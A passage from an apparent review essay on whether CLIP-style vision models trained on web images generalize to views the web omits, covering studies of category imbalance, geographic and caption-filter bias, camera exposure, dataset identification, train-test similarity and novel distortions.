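In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (NeurIPS 2024), Wen, Zhao and colleagues measured how much harm category imbalance does. They found similarly extreme imbalance in several web collections. For each model, they calculated the rank correlation between how often a category occurs in training and how accurately the model recognises it. This correlation is closely related to the covariance in the critic's formula, but it is calculated over categories instead of single views. A correlation of zero would mean that the model recognises rare categories no less accurately than common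 ones. CLIP's correlation was weaker than that of ordinary classifiers trained on the same kind of data, and it weakened further as the training sets grew.

Wen and colleagues attribute this to how CLIP trains. An ordinary classifier always chooses among all its categories, so the common ones compete for every image. CLIP only chooses among the captions in the current batch. A batch of 1,024 images from the captioned ImageNet set covers only about 600 of the 1,000 categories, so when a rare category comes up, many of the common ones are absent. They tested this explanation by giving ordinary classifiers a random subset of categories at each step. With about 100 categories at a time, the classifiers favoured common categories much less and came close to a CLIP model trained on simple template captions.

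They also trained CLIP models on samples of LAIONet, which Shirali and Hardt selected by caption, cut down to the size of the captioned ImageNet set. The web's imbalance made these models more biased, but greater variety within each category reduced the bias. As the training data grew to as many as 3 million images, accuracy improved and bias shrank. More descriptive captions also helped. Fang and colleagues found no benefit from language, but they measured accuracy on shifted images rather than the treatment of rare categories, so the two findings are compatible.

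This result helps the defenders because it gives a mechanism by which a model can learn from a lopsided sample without fully inheriting its proportions. But the correlation is between categories, and no such correlation would reveal what is missing within one. "Stove" can be a common category online even if it includes almost no images of greasy stoves at night.

### A billion pictures without captions or filters

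Goyal, Duval and colleagues at Meta (2022) took the defenders' idea further by dropping the selection steps that a collector controls. In *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images*, they trained models called SEER on a billion public Instagram images drawn at random. They excluded images from the European Union because of its privacy law, but applied no other filter. The training used no labels or captions, so images didn't need accompanying text to be included. A sample of 10 million images came from 192 countries. Of the six steps between a view and a test image, this approach removes captioning and filtering, but someone still has to photograph the view and post the image.

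After this, the researchers trained the models further on ImageNet's labelled images and tested them on shifted sets, with these results (accuracy in percent):

| First stage of training | Parameters | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, with labels | 693 million | 82.1 | 71.3 | 27.7 | 44.1 |
| ImageNet, without labels | 693 million | 82.9 | 71.8 | 32.0 | 44.7 |
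| Instagram, without labels | 693 million | 84.5 | 74.7 | 40.2 | 54.3 |
| Instagram, without labels | 10 billion | 85.8 | 76.2 | 45.6 | 60.2 |

The two middle rows make the cleanest comparison because the network and training method are the same. Switching from ImageNet to Instagram added only 1.6 points on ImageNet but 8.2 on sketches and 9.6 on ObjectNet. The Instagram set was also almost 800 times as large, so the table can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. But the earlier finding that quantity alone leaves models on the line suggests that variety accounts for much of the gain. The training method matters too, since a smaller network trained only on ImageNet, by a different method without labels, reached 50.7% on ObjectNet.

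Goyal and colleagues also tested the models on Dollar Street, a set of 16,073 images of objects from 289 households in 54 countries. They counted an answer as correct if the right name was among the model's top five. Moving from the ImageNet model to the largest Instagram model raised accuracy from 48.3% to 59.7% for low-income households and from 77.9% to 86.6% for high-income households. They stress that the relative improvement in accuracy was largest for the poorest homes, at 24% against 11% for high-income homes. However, the Instagram model made 39% fewer errors on high-income homes and only 22% fewer on low-income ones. The accuracy gap between the two groups narrowed from about 30 points to 27.

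The largest model scored higher on European homes (85.6%) than on those of any other region, even though the Instagram set left out the European Union. This favours the defenders, because it shows that a model can do well on places that one of its collections omits. But the model may have learned what it needed from similar homes elsewhere, or from the ImageNet images in its later training, which Goyal and colleagues describe as mostly Western.

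### No other source of comparable size

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, a paper from a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that in practice only the open Internet offers enough variety. The team puts the supply at hundreds of billions of images, videos and texts. It considers three alternatives, recordings of robot hands at work, first-person video and data from wearable sensors, too small and too uniform, and expects no deployment of hardware to match the Internet in the foreseeable future. The team adds that everyday video contains a great deal of implicit physics, such as the fact that objects continue to exist when they pass out of sight.

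The same paper acknowledges that web data has limits. Physical structure is only implicit in raw pixels, and extracting it is the main difficulty. The most important events, such as dangerous equipment failures, may never appear in a fixed training set, and physical systems keep changing after the data is collected. It therefore proposes a funnel that starts with web video, narrows to a much smaller set that is filtered and partly synthetic, and ends with a small set of real recordings of the robot's own task.

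This is a strong reason to train on the web. Goyal and colleagues' Instagram set was more than 60,000 times the size of Dollar Street, and no one is going to commission a billion photographs of homes. But the argument shows only that the web is the best source available, and it may still be too narrow. Nor is it a reason to *test* on the web, since a random sample of 10,000 views is precise enough and small enough to collect by hand.

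### Frontier models and easy questions

Most of these results are for models from 2022 or earlier, and today's systems are far more capable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a recent measure of how well they handle ordinary things. This Google benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, some with pictures. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign.

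The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the five models averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols.

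The single-try scores are more impressive than they look, because Kelly and colleagues chose the questions for difficulty. They kept a question only if at least one of five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries. This selection bias runs in the opposite direction from the critic's, because it should make the error rate higher than on easy questions.

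Whether the scores support the claim that the web is broad enough depends on where the pictures came from, which the selection rules don't restrict. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions that had not leaked onto the Internet, and each had to target a single ability, stump at least one model and seem simple to people. A question that meets these requirements could be about an old web photograph, a photograph taken that morning or a computer-generated scene. The results are therefore evidence against the suspicion that models merely remember the answers, but they can't show how models do on views that never reach the web.

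It is just as hard to use the visual errors as evidence against web-scraped training images. Models have difficulty counting mugs without steam, but this may have little to do with how many mugs they trained on. To blame the training images, a critic would have to show that the same questions become harder when the mugs are of a kind that people seldom photograph.

### Images the web did not select

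To succeed, the defenders' case has to show that the gains hold on images that the web did not select. Suppose again that one view in ten never gets online. Then

true error = 0.9 × (error on views that can get online) + 0.1 × (error on the rest).

Suppose a model's error is 30% on views that web images cover and 50% on the views they miss, which make up 10% of cases. Training on a broader crawl then cuts the error on covered views to 10%. If the error on missing views falls in proportion, to about 17%, the true error is 10.7%. If it doesn't fall at all, the true error is 14%. A test made of web images gives 10% either way, so it can't show whether the model has learned to handle unfamiliar views or has only learned more of the web.

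Several of the natural shifts test models on other images from the web. ImageNetV2 repeats ImageNet's method of collecting images, and ImageNet-A consists of photographs that an earlier model got wrong, downloaded from Flickr, DuckDuckGo and other sites. Good results on these tests are evidence that a model trained on one part of the web can work on another.

The evidence from elsewhere is thinner. OpenAI acknowledged in 2021 that CLIP still generalized poorly to images its training set did not cover. Its example was a standard set of handwritten digits, on which CLIP scored 88% and people scored 99.75%. Goyal and colleagues tested their models on pictures from camera traps, which photograph wildlife without a photographer. The largest Instagram model scored 78.9%, only 2 points more than the model trained on ImageNet's labels. However, all the models had first trained on pictures from the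 same cameras, which would shrink any difference between them.

A fair test would use pictures from outside the web that none of the models had trained on, to check whether models trained on broad crawls keep their lead in both plain accuracy and effective robustness. ObjectNet comes closest among the sets in the table because people took its photographs specifically for the dataset. Switching from ImageNet to Instagram added 9.6 points on ObjectNet.

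## What web image collections contain and leave out

How far a model has to generalize depends on how much web collections leave out. Nobody can list the missing views, but researchers have measured several of the steps that determine which views a collection includes.

### Where the pictures come from

Geographic gaps were an early concern, and in 2017 *No Classification without Representation* (Shankar, Halpern and colleagues) assessed how well open image collections covered the developing world. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) reports that several studies found too many images from North America and Europe in ImageNet and other hand-labelled collections. It then examines three much larger web collections: Re-LAION-2B-en (the English part of LAION-5B after a safety clean-up), DataComp-1B and CC12M (called CC in Liu and He's experiment).

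Web images rarely come with a reliable record of where they were taken, so the study uses captions to work out the country. The researchers chose 20 everyday things, such as houses, kitchens, roads and flags. For each one, they drew up to a million image-caption pairs from each collection whose captions included its name. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model picked out any place names, and software looked up the closest matches in GeoNames, a database of the world's places. Gemini then used these matches to choose a country, since a name like Cambridge can refer to a place in Britain or the United States. Finally, a classifier trained on crowd workers' judgements removed images that didn't show the thing. On 5,000 captions that the researchers had labelled by hand, 91% of the countries Gemini named were correct, and it found 93% of those it should have.

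The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of captions that gave a location, African countries for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%. In Re-LAION, 15 countries accounted for 77.2% of the captions that gave a location. Twelve of the top 15 countries were the same in all three collections, so combining the collections would do little to even out the countries' shares.

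A country's share closely followed the size of its economy, with a correlation of 0.84 in Re-LAION. The correlation was only 0.26 with population and 0.34 with the number of internet users. If everyone online were equally likely to post captioned photographs, the shares should have followed the number of internet users much more closely. Part of the imbalance comes from looking only at English captions. Among Re-LAION's Spanish captions, South America's share was 26.4%.

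For eight of the things, Basu and colleagues compared each country's share of the images with its share of the real things, using sources such as United Nations statistics. This allows for real differences between countries, such as a landlocked country having no seaside beaches. They called a country underrepresented if its share of images was less than two-thirds of its real share, and overrepresented if that share was more than one and a half times its real share. On average, 33.8% of countries were underrepresented and 32.4% overrepresented. For houses, the figures were 47.5% and 14.5%. The United States was consistently overrepresented, while Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti were often underrepresented.

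Having many images from a country doesn't guarantee variety. To measure variety, the researchers computed the similarity of every pair of images in a set of N, using CLIP, and arranged the results in a table K. If λ₁, …, λ_N are the eigenvalues of K ÷ N, then

diversity = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

The result is 1 if all the images are identical and N if they have nothing in common, so it acts as a count of distinct images. It correlated moderately (0.54) with the number of images from a country. Norway had more images than Mexico but less variety, because most of its images showed mountains, scenic views and bridges. Kitchens and bedrooms had the lowest diversity of the 20 things, averaging 4.6 per country, while shops had the highest, at 16.4. CLIP may understate the variety of kitchens it represents poorly, but the low score suggests that even a large set of kitchen images can be repetitive.

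Generated pictures are unlikely to fill these gaps. Basu and colleagues used Stable Diffusion v1.3, an image generator trained on LAION's English images, to generate 250 pictures of each thing in each country. The pictures looked fairly realistic, but real images were on average 2.7 times as diverse.

The main uncertainty in the country shares comes from captions that give no clue to the location. These made up 55.1% of the Re-LAION captions, 57.6% of the DataComp ones and 58.0% of those in CC12M. Taking 57% as a round figure,

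Africa's share of all images = 0.43 × 3.8% + 0.57 × (Africa's share of unlocated images).

If Africa's share of the unlocated images is also 3.8%, the total stays at 3.8%. If it is 10%, the total is 7.3%. The study can't show which total is closer to the truth, because nobody can reliably check guesses about location from the pictures alone.

Locations are missing most often from captions of home interiors. In Re-LAION, 83.0% of kitchen captions lacked a location, compared with 16.8% of hotel captions. Hotels have a commercial reason to name their town that people showing off a new kitchen lack. The country shares are therefore better evidence about hotels than about the Kenyan stoves in the earlier example.

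### What the CLIP filter discards

An image needs alt text to enter LAION or DataComp. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Agnew and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the home pages of the million most popular websites, where 22.1% of images had no alt text. Among the images with alt text, 10.9% had something useless, such as "blank".

Hong and colleagues then audited the next step, in which CLIP compares each image with its text. They applied DataComp's filter to 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, keeping the 30% with the highest similarity. For various kinds of pair, they calculated the pass rate, the percentage the filter kept.

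The filter's pass rate varied widely by language. In a random sample of 100,000 pairs, 35.5% had English text, and 48% of these passed. No other common language had a pass rate above about 35%. Since 30% of all pairs pass, English pairs make up roughly 0.355 × 0.48 ÷ 0.30 = 57% of those kept, and the rest pass at an average rate of about 20%. This is unsurprising, because OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions, but it means the filter removes many images because of the language of the accompanying text.

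The audit also found lower pass rates for most non-Western web domains and news sites. But when the researchers grouped pairs by server location, India had the highest pass rate among countries with many pairs, at 43%, and Japan had the lowest, at 10%. India has many English-language websites, so language probably explains much of the geographic pattern. The gap between Western and non-Western sources was smaller for English text alone, but it remained. Server location is only a rough guide to where a site comes from, since a shop in Nairobi can rent a server in the United States.

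The type of website mattered even more. About 65% of pairs from stock photo sites passed, compared with about 15% from social networks. Stock photographers sell clean, well-lit pictures with careful descriptions, while people on social networks often post snapshots with a joke or no description. In the critic's invented example, photogenic views were 44% more likely than ordinary ones to pass each step. Pairs from stock photo sites were more than four times as likely to pass as pairs from social networks, although this compares types of website, not types of view.

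The filter can also widen an existing imbalance, which Hong and colleagues call exclusion amplification. They ran Amazon's face analysis software on about 11,000 images with a single face. Images labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards. But the filter does not always favour the larger group. When the researchers grouped faces by resemblance to a database of people who had reported their own race, the Black and Latino groups had higher pass rates than the much larger White group, and the Asian group had the lowest. All these labels are guesses by software, which makes more mistakes for some groups than for others.

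Pass rates alone can't show whether a pair failed because of its text or because CLIP didn't recognise the picture. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some groups may appear more often on sites with good alt text. The critic's argument about selection bias depends on the cases where CLIP didn't recognise the picture, and people would have to check whether the rejected captions were accurate to count them.

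### Photographers' habits and camera settings

Selection begins when someone decides what to photograph and how. People usually photograph an object to show it, so they put it near the centre, make it large enough to see and choose an angle that makes it easy to recognise. A chair appears upright and from the front or side, seldom from underneath. A robot crossing a room might see the same chair half hidden by a table, at the edge of the frame or from ankle height. Nearly all the mugs Torralba and Efros describe have their handles on the right, a small example of a preferred viewpoint.

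Later selection can strengthen this tendency. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) used recognition models to count the kinds of object in each image. YFCC's Flickr photographs had the most kinds per image and DataComp's images had the fewest. The researchers suggest that DataComp's low count comes from its other filter, which favours images that resemble ImageNet's, and those tend to show a single object.

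Camera settings are easier to study than viewpoints because many cameras store them in the image file. Three settings control how bright a picture comes out: the size of the lens opening, written as an f-number N (a larger N means a smaller opening); the time t for which the shutter stays open, in seconds; and the ISO number, which sets how strongly the camera responds to light. The exposure value combines all three:

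EV = log₂(N² ÷ t) − log₂(ISO ÷ 100).

A change of 1 EV halves or doubles the exposure. Different settings can give the same value. At ISO 100, for example, f/8 with 1/125 of a second and f/5.6 with 1/250 of a second both give an EV of about 13, so the two pictures will be equally bright.

In *SNAP*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) looked up the camera settings for photographs in 13 collections, including ImageNet, LAION-400M and part of YFCC. They found that 72% of the photographs were taken in an automatic mode, which aims for a well-exposed picture. The settings clustered at a few common values, and the exposure values suggested that most of the pictures were taken in well-lit places, indoors or outdoors. Dim rooms and badly exposed pictures were therefore rare.

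However, only 44.7 million of the 980 million images that the researchers could download still had all three settings. Such images made up 61.6% of the original set for the YFCC part but 1.4% for LAION-400M. The evidence is therefore much better for Flickr photographs than for web crawls, whose images often lose this information before a crawler reaches them.

To find out whether the imbalance matters, Kotseruba and Tsotsos photographed objects on a table covered in grey cloth in a blacked-out room, with the camera on a tripod. Two lamps lit the table at either 1,000 lux, about as bright as an overcast day, or 10 lux, about as bright as twilight. They photographed ten kinds of object, including cups, backpacks and phones, in ten arrangements each. For every arrangement, they used every combination of 18 shutter times, seven ISO values and five lens openings. They discarded pictures that were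 almost completely black or white, which left 37,558.

They tested 23 image classifiers. Only two, both CLIP models, had an average accuracy close to their ImageNet score, and accuracy for the rest was 10% to 50% lower. But on well-exposed pictures, eight of the ten best models did at least as well as on ImageNet. The objects were therefore easy for the better models, and exposure caused most of the difficulty. Accuracy also varied between pictures that looked almost the same. Even for the top five models, it fluctuated widely in nearly 10% of the groups of pictures showing the same arrangement at the same exposure.

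The results partly support the defenders of web data. Every classifier that scored above 80% had trained on at least 400 million images. One CLIP model trained on two billion LAION images stayed above 70% even on nearly black and nearly white pictures. Kotseruba and Tsotsos point out that LAION has a wider range of exposures than the other collections. But the models with the most training images were also the largest, so the experiment can't separate the effect of varied exposures from the effect of model size.

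The researchers also showed 8,600 of the pictures to 43 people, for a fifth of a second each, and asked what the objects were or how many there were. People averaged 66% correct, while the best of 13 small, open vision-language models, Qwen2-VL-7B, averaged 77%. People scored lower because they could see almost nothing in the darkest pictures. On well-exposed pictures, people peaked at 89% and the best model at 80%. The test used one camera and showed objects from their usual viewpoints, so it did not measure recognition of, for example, chairs seen from underneath.

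It did turn up an unplanned example of how a collection can leave out views of things that did not yet exist. Most ImageNet-trained models recognised fewer than 30% of the phones, often labelling them iPods. ImageNet's "phone" pictures mostly show flip phones and phones with keyboards, because most date from before 2009. Its "iPod" pictures include early iPhones, which look much more like today's phones.

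Models also pick up traces of how a picture was taken and processed. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, found that an image's position in an encoder's feature space depends on its content, the camera model and processing such as JPEG compression. A search for similar pictures may therefore favour pictures from the same kind of camera. This could also affect image collections when people use such encoders to choose what to include, although the size of any effect would depend on the encoder and the mix of cameras.

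### Choosing by caption or by sight

Two collectors can start with the same web pages and still end up with different pictures. Shirali and Hardt explain the greater variety of LAIONet, their remake of ImageNet from LAION's captions, by what the selector was able to see. Let X be an image and T its caption. If the decision to select depends only on the caption, then

p(X | T, selected) = p(X | T).

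Among images with the same caption, selection leaves the mix of appearances as it was. If the selector also looks at the image, Bayes' rule gives

p(X | T, selected) = p(X | T) × P(selected | X, T) ÷ P(selected | T),

and images that look right to the selector become more common.

Suppose that 100 pictures have the caption "German shepherd", and that 80 are clear portraits while 20 show a dog half hidden by furniture. Selecting by caption keeps all 100, so 20% of the dogs are half hidden. If workers instead review the pictures and approve 95% of the portraits and 40% of the others, they keep 76 and 8, so the share of half-hidden dogs drops to 9.5%. Selecting by caption doesn't cause this drop because the caption describes what the picture shows but contains very little about how it looks.

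Captions can mislead, too. Shirali and Hardt found category names in 21 million of LAION's captions, but "puma" on the web more often refers to the sportswear brand than to the animal, so they also checked captions against the category's definition. They then removed images with the category's name written in the picture, to make sure that each caption described an object and not just the text in the image.

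CLIP recognised the objects in LAIONet almost as well as those in ImageNet, which suggests that most of the pictures match their labels and that the set's greater variety isn't just due to mistakes. When MPNet, a different language model, replaced CLIP for comparing the texts, the accuracy of ImageNet-trained models still fell by 10 to 15 percentage points on the new set.

Two further tests checked for signs that the images' appearance had influenced their selection for ImageNet. One used the original Flickr text, which Fang and colleagues had recovered for about a third of the images. If the images had been selected by text alone, the text should have fitted their categories well. It did for many images, but for some it fitted poorly, and on average at least 5% of the other categories were a better fit for the text of those images. Their selection must therefore have depended on something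 besides the text.

For the other test, Shirali and Hardt matched the text of each ImageNet picture to the LAION picture with the most similar caption. The LAION pictures were more varied in almost 70% of categories, even though the captions nearly matched. This test is less decisive because it also changes the source of the pictures from Flickr to the wider web. A Flickr user and an online shop can write the same caption for very different pictures. The best evidence is still their comparison of later test sets made by ImageNet's method. Only the workers' level of agreement differed between those sets, and stricter agreement produced more uniform pictures.

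To get varied images, Shirali and Hardt recommend choosing them by a short caption. LAION and DataComp follow this advice only in part, because both also use CLIP to check every image before including it.

### What makes collections easy to tell apart

All these selection steps should make collections differ, and Liu and He's network correctly identified which collection an image came from 84.7% of the time. Researchers disagree about whether it relied on what the pictures show or on technical traces.

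Liu and He thought technical traces were not the main explanation. When they added noise or blur to all the images, which should hide compression marks, accuracy stayed above 75%. They also trained a network to name collections and then reused its features to sort ImageNet pictures into categories. Its accuracy reached up to 34.8%, compared with 6.7% for a network with random weights, so it had learned something about content. But a tiny network with only 7,000 parameters named the right collection 72.4% of the time, far more often than the human volunteers, and so small a network probably didn't understand the pictures better than people did.

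Zeng and colleagues investigated which cues identify the collection an image came from by removing most of the information from each image and training a new classifier on what remained. They used the same three collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp, so random guessing gives 33.3% accuracy.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original image | 82.0% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
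| A map of distances from the camera | 73.1% |
| A map of object types, such as wall or sky | 69.8% |
| A paragraph describing the image, written by a model | 66.1% |
| One sentence describing the image, written by a model | 63.8% |
| The image's pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| The image's average colour | 48.5% |

The descriptions are the most informative case because text can't directly carry compression marks. A classifier given only a one-sentence description of each picture was still right almost twice as often as chance. As their sources would suggest, YFCC had more outdoor scenes and groups of people, while DataComp had more products and digital graphics on plain backgrounds. Even average colour helped tell the collections apart, because YFCC's pictures are darker.

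Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that much of the signal comes from image size. The three collections have different typical resolutions, and the software enlarges small pictures and shrinks large ones to fit the networks' fixed input size, usually 224 by 224 pixels. Enlarged pictures look smoother than shrunken ones, so a network can use this difference to predict the original size and, from that, the collection. Liu and He had assumed that resizing would prevent the network from using resolution directly.

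To test this, Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three networks to identify which collection an image came from, then gave them computer-generated textures that depicted nothing. The networks had clearly learned to use size. They assigned between 746 and 831 of 1,000 textures to DataComp when the textures measured 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in that collection. At 640 by 640 pixels, where CC images are more common, they assigned between 493 and 571 to CC.

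But size can't be the only cue. When the researchers tried to weaken it by shrinking every image to 112 by 112 pixels and enlarging it again, accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%, which is still about twice the chance level. Some of the loss must come from the fine detail that shrinking destroys. In another experiment, the networks received only the difference between each image and a resized copy of it, and scored 88–89%. That difference consists mostly of edges and fine texture, so it contains outlines of objects as well as traces of resizing, and the high score doesn't show that resizing traces are enough on their own.

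Saleknia and Sabokrou propose a different measure. They used software to sort images into three groups by the similarity of their features from DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels. The software had no information about the collections. At best, its groups matched the collections for 47% of images. The same method matched 82% of images to the right category in CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten kinds of object. Resolution did not affect the grouping. When the researchers mixed DataComp images with sharpened, higher-resolution copies, the method separated the two versions no better than chance, while a trained classifier was right 95% of the time. They conclude that earlier research greatly overstated the differences in content between the collections.

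The grouping method probably understates the differences between collections, however. It divides images by their largest differences, which may not be the ones that separate the collections. Suppose two collections each contain half street scenes and half kitchens, but one has only gas stoves and the other only wood fires. Sorting the images into two groups would separate streets from kitchens and score 50%, the same as guessing, even though the kitchens differ consistently between collections. A trained classifier has the opposite weakness because it will use any difference that helps, including image size.

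The true difference in content therefore probably lies between the two results, and the 63.8% from one-sentence descriptions is a reasonable estimate of how well content alone can identify a collection. That figure may still be slightly too high, because the model wrote the descriptions from the images and could have picked up the kind of technical traces that Ramos and colleagues describe.

This weakens one step in the critic's case. If two of the three collections were samples of the same population, accuracy could not exceed 66.7%. The original 84.7% is well above that limit, but some of it comes from image size, and both scores from written descriptions are just below the limit. On the descriptions alone, two of the collections could still have the same content, but the themes in the pictures make this unlikely. Saleknia and Sabokrou inspected images that their method had grouped correctly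 and found mostly people, clothing and interiors in CC, products in DataComp and outdoor scenes in YFCC, much as Zeng and colleagues had.

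## Whether high scores come from test images that resemble the training images

Since most test images came from the web, a crawl of hundreds of millions of web pictures is bound to contain some of them, along with many that look very similar. Critics and defenders first disagree about whether these pictures explain the high scores. A score that depends on them shows familiarity with the Internet, but a model that does just as well without them has learned something more general. Researchers can test this by removing these pictures from the training set, retraining the model and comparing the scores.

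### How to measure similarity

Comparing two pictures pixel by pixel doesn't work well, because moving the camera slightly changes almost every pixel. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, used the image encoder of a CLIP model instead. If the encoder turns a training image x into the vector u and a test image t into the vector v, then

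similarity(x, t) = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|),

which is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, and it reflects both what the pictures show and their style. The similarity between a test image and a whole training set is the similarity to its closest match in that set.

By this measure, some tests were much more familiar to CLIP than their makers had intended. ImageNet-Sketch consists of black-and-white sketches of ImageNet's categories and was meant to be unlike ImageNet's training photographs. A sketch's closest match typically has a similarity of about 0.65 in ImageNet and about 0.8 in LAION's release of 400 million pairs. LAION also has near copies of 1,553 of the 50,889 sketches, while ImageNet has near copies of 18. Neither collection has near copies of the images in ObjectNet, whose makers had people take new photographs, and the closest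 matches in the two collections are about equally similar.

CLIP was more accurate on sketches that resembled images in LAION. It recognised 69% of those with near copies there and 35% of those with the most distant matches. This suggests that resemblance raises scores, but it is only a correlation. Common objects may be easier to recognise for other reasons, and they also have more pictures online, so their closest matches will tend to be closer.

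### Removing the close matches

To test whether the matches caused the high scores, Mayilvahanan and colleagues had to decide which ones were too close. They used ImageNet as the standard. For each test image t, they found the similarity of its closest match in ImageNet's training set, m(t), and then deleted every LAION image x for which

similarity(x, t) > m(t)

for at least one test image. If the ImageNet photograph closest to a sketch of a violin has a similarity of 0.65, every LAION picture with a higher similarity to that sketch has to go. After this, LAION is no closer to the test than ImageNet is, so a CLIP model trained on it has no unfair advantage over an ImageNet model.

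The team started with about 200 million LAION images, after discarding duplicates within the collection, and added ImageNet's training images. They then trained a new CLIP model on each reduced set, with these results (accuracy in percent):

| Close matches removed | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 44.0 |
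| To ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 | 44.1 |
| To ObjectNet | 0.3 million | 68.8 | 50.1 | 72.8 | 43.7 |
| To all six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 44.4 |

Accuracy on sketches fell by only 5.4 points when a new CLIP model was trained without the images that closely matched the test sketches. An ordinary ImageNet model that scored 68.3% on ImageNet would be expected to score about 14% on sketches, and the new CLIP model scored some 31 points more than that. Similarity of this kind was therefore not enough to explain CLIP's scores.

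A more drastic experiment shows that similar images do matter. Accuracy dropped quickly when the team removed the 50, 100 or 150 million images most similar to a test set, but removing the 100 million least similar ones did not lower it. The two results are compatible because removing the quarter of the collection most similar to the test set probably removes most pictures of the tested objects, while the 8.3 million deletions removed only images that were closer to the test images than anything in ImageNet.

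The similarity measure is a weakness because it comes from a CLIP model. If CLIP represents a certain kind of view badly, it may rate two similar pictures of that kind as dissimilar. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee they found every highly similar image.

### Removing a whole style

Deleting the close matches to a set of sketches leaves other sketches in the training data. The follow-up by much of the same team, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore removed a whole style of image. The researchers labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural images, renditions or ambiguous cases. Renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art, simplify the fine texture of real things, which natural images keep. The researchers then trained classifiers to sort the rest of the collection, set strictly enough that 98% of the images accepted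 for a style belonged to it.

At least 7.9% of the 200 million LAION images were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. The first study's reduced set, which excluded close matches to all six tests, still contained at least 6.4% renditions. The CLIP model trained on that set was therefore trained without the pictures most like the test sketches, but with millions of other drawings and paintings.

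The researchers next trained CLIP models on three sets of 57 million images each. They also removed images of the wrong style from the test sets, some of which contained many such images. The scores below are averages over several of these cleaned test sets.

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
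| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when it was trained without them. The second row shows that adding only renditions to the natural images was enough to restore the score, so the advantage of a random LAION sample came from its renditions and not from its many ambiguous pictures, such as collages. The loss was about the same proportion for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so adding more photographs alone seems unlikely to make up for it.

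The two studies agree if we distinguish similarity to a particular picture from similarity in style. To recognize a sketch of a violin, for example, CLIP doesn't need to have trained on a very similar picture, but it needs to have trained on pictures drawn in a similar way. It can then combine what it learned about sketches with what it learned about violins. Photographs help to some extent, since models that trained on more of them needed fewer renditions to reach a given score.

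The defenders can point out that on natural images, the kind a kitchen robot would encounter, the model trained without renditions did as well as the others. The critics can reply that CLIP appeared to handle new styles only because the web had already supplied them. The critics' complaint depends on whether a greasy stove at night is more like a new photograph in a familiar style or like a new style. These experiments don't settle that, because they removed paintings and sketches, which are easy to define, and not conditions such as darkness, grease or an odd viewpoint.

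### Distortions that the web does not contain

Researchers can also make test pictures that are unlike anything in the training set, instead of removing pictures from it. ImageNet-C, a standard robustness test from 2019, did this for ImageNet models by adding noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage to ImageNet photographs. But *LAION-C* reports that similar pictures were easy to find in LAION.

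The LAION-C team therefore designed six distortions that should be very rare online, and applied each at five strengths to ImageNet photographs in 16 broad categories, such as dogs, boats and chairs. To check that these distortions were less familiar than those in ImageNet-C, the team compared the distribution of CLIP's features for each test's images with the distribution for LAION's. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C, and a larger distance means the images are less alike.

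Nineteen people took the same test in a dark laboratory and gave 11,400 answers in total. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The table compares them with EVA-G, the most accurate model in the test's detailed results.

| Distortion | What it does to the photograph | EVA-G | Best observer | Average observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | 48.8% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
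| Vertical lines | Redraws it in short, slanting strokes | 53.6% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Glitched | Shifts blocks sideways and separates the colours | 70.8% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of squares in a checkerboard pattern | 97.2% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers it with up to 1,000 squares, circles and stars | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | Covers it with up to 1,200 scraps of other photographs | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |
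| Average | | 67.5% | 55.2% | 47.0% |

Each person saw only two of the distortions, so the 55.2% combines the best scores of different people. One model still scored 12 points higher. Its lead came from the last three distortions, and the best observer beat it on the first three. Another model, EVA02-L, beat the best observer on vertical lines and nearly matched them on glitched pictures. Two general-purpose systems from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1% and 50.2%, also above the average person. A few years earlier, people had been far better than any model at recognising distorted pictures.

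This is good evidence for the defenders. People don't post photographs of dogs covered with 1,000 coloured shapes, so the models can't have learned to handle them from many such pictures and must have learned to use whatever information remains.

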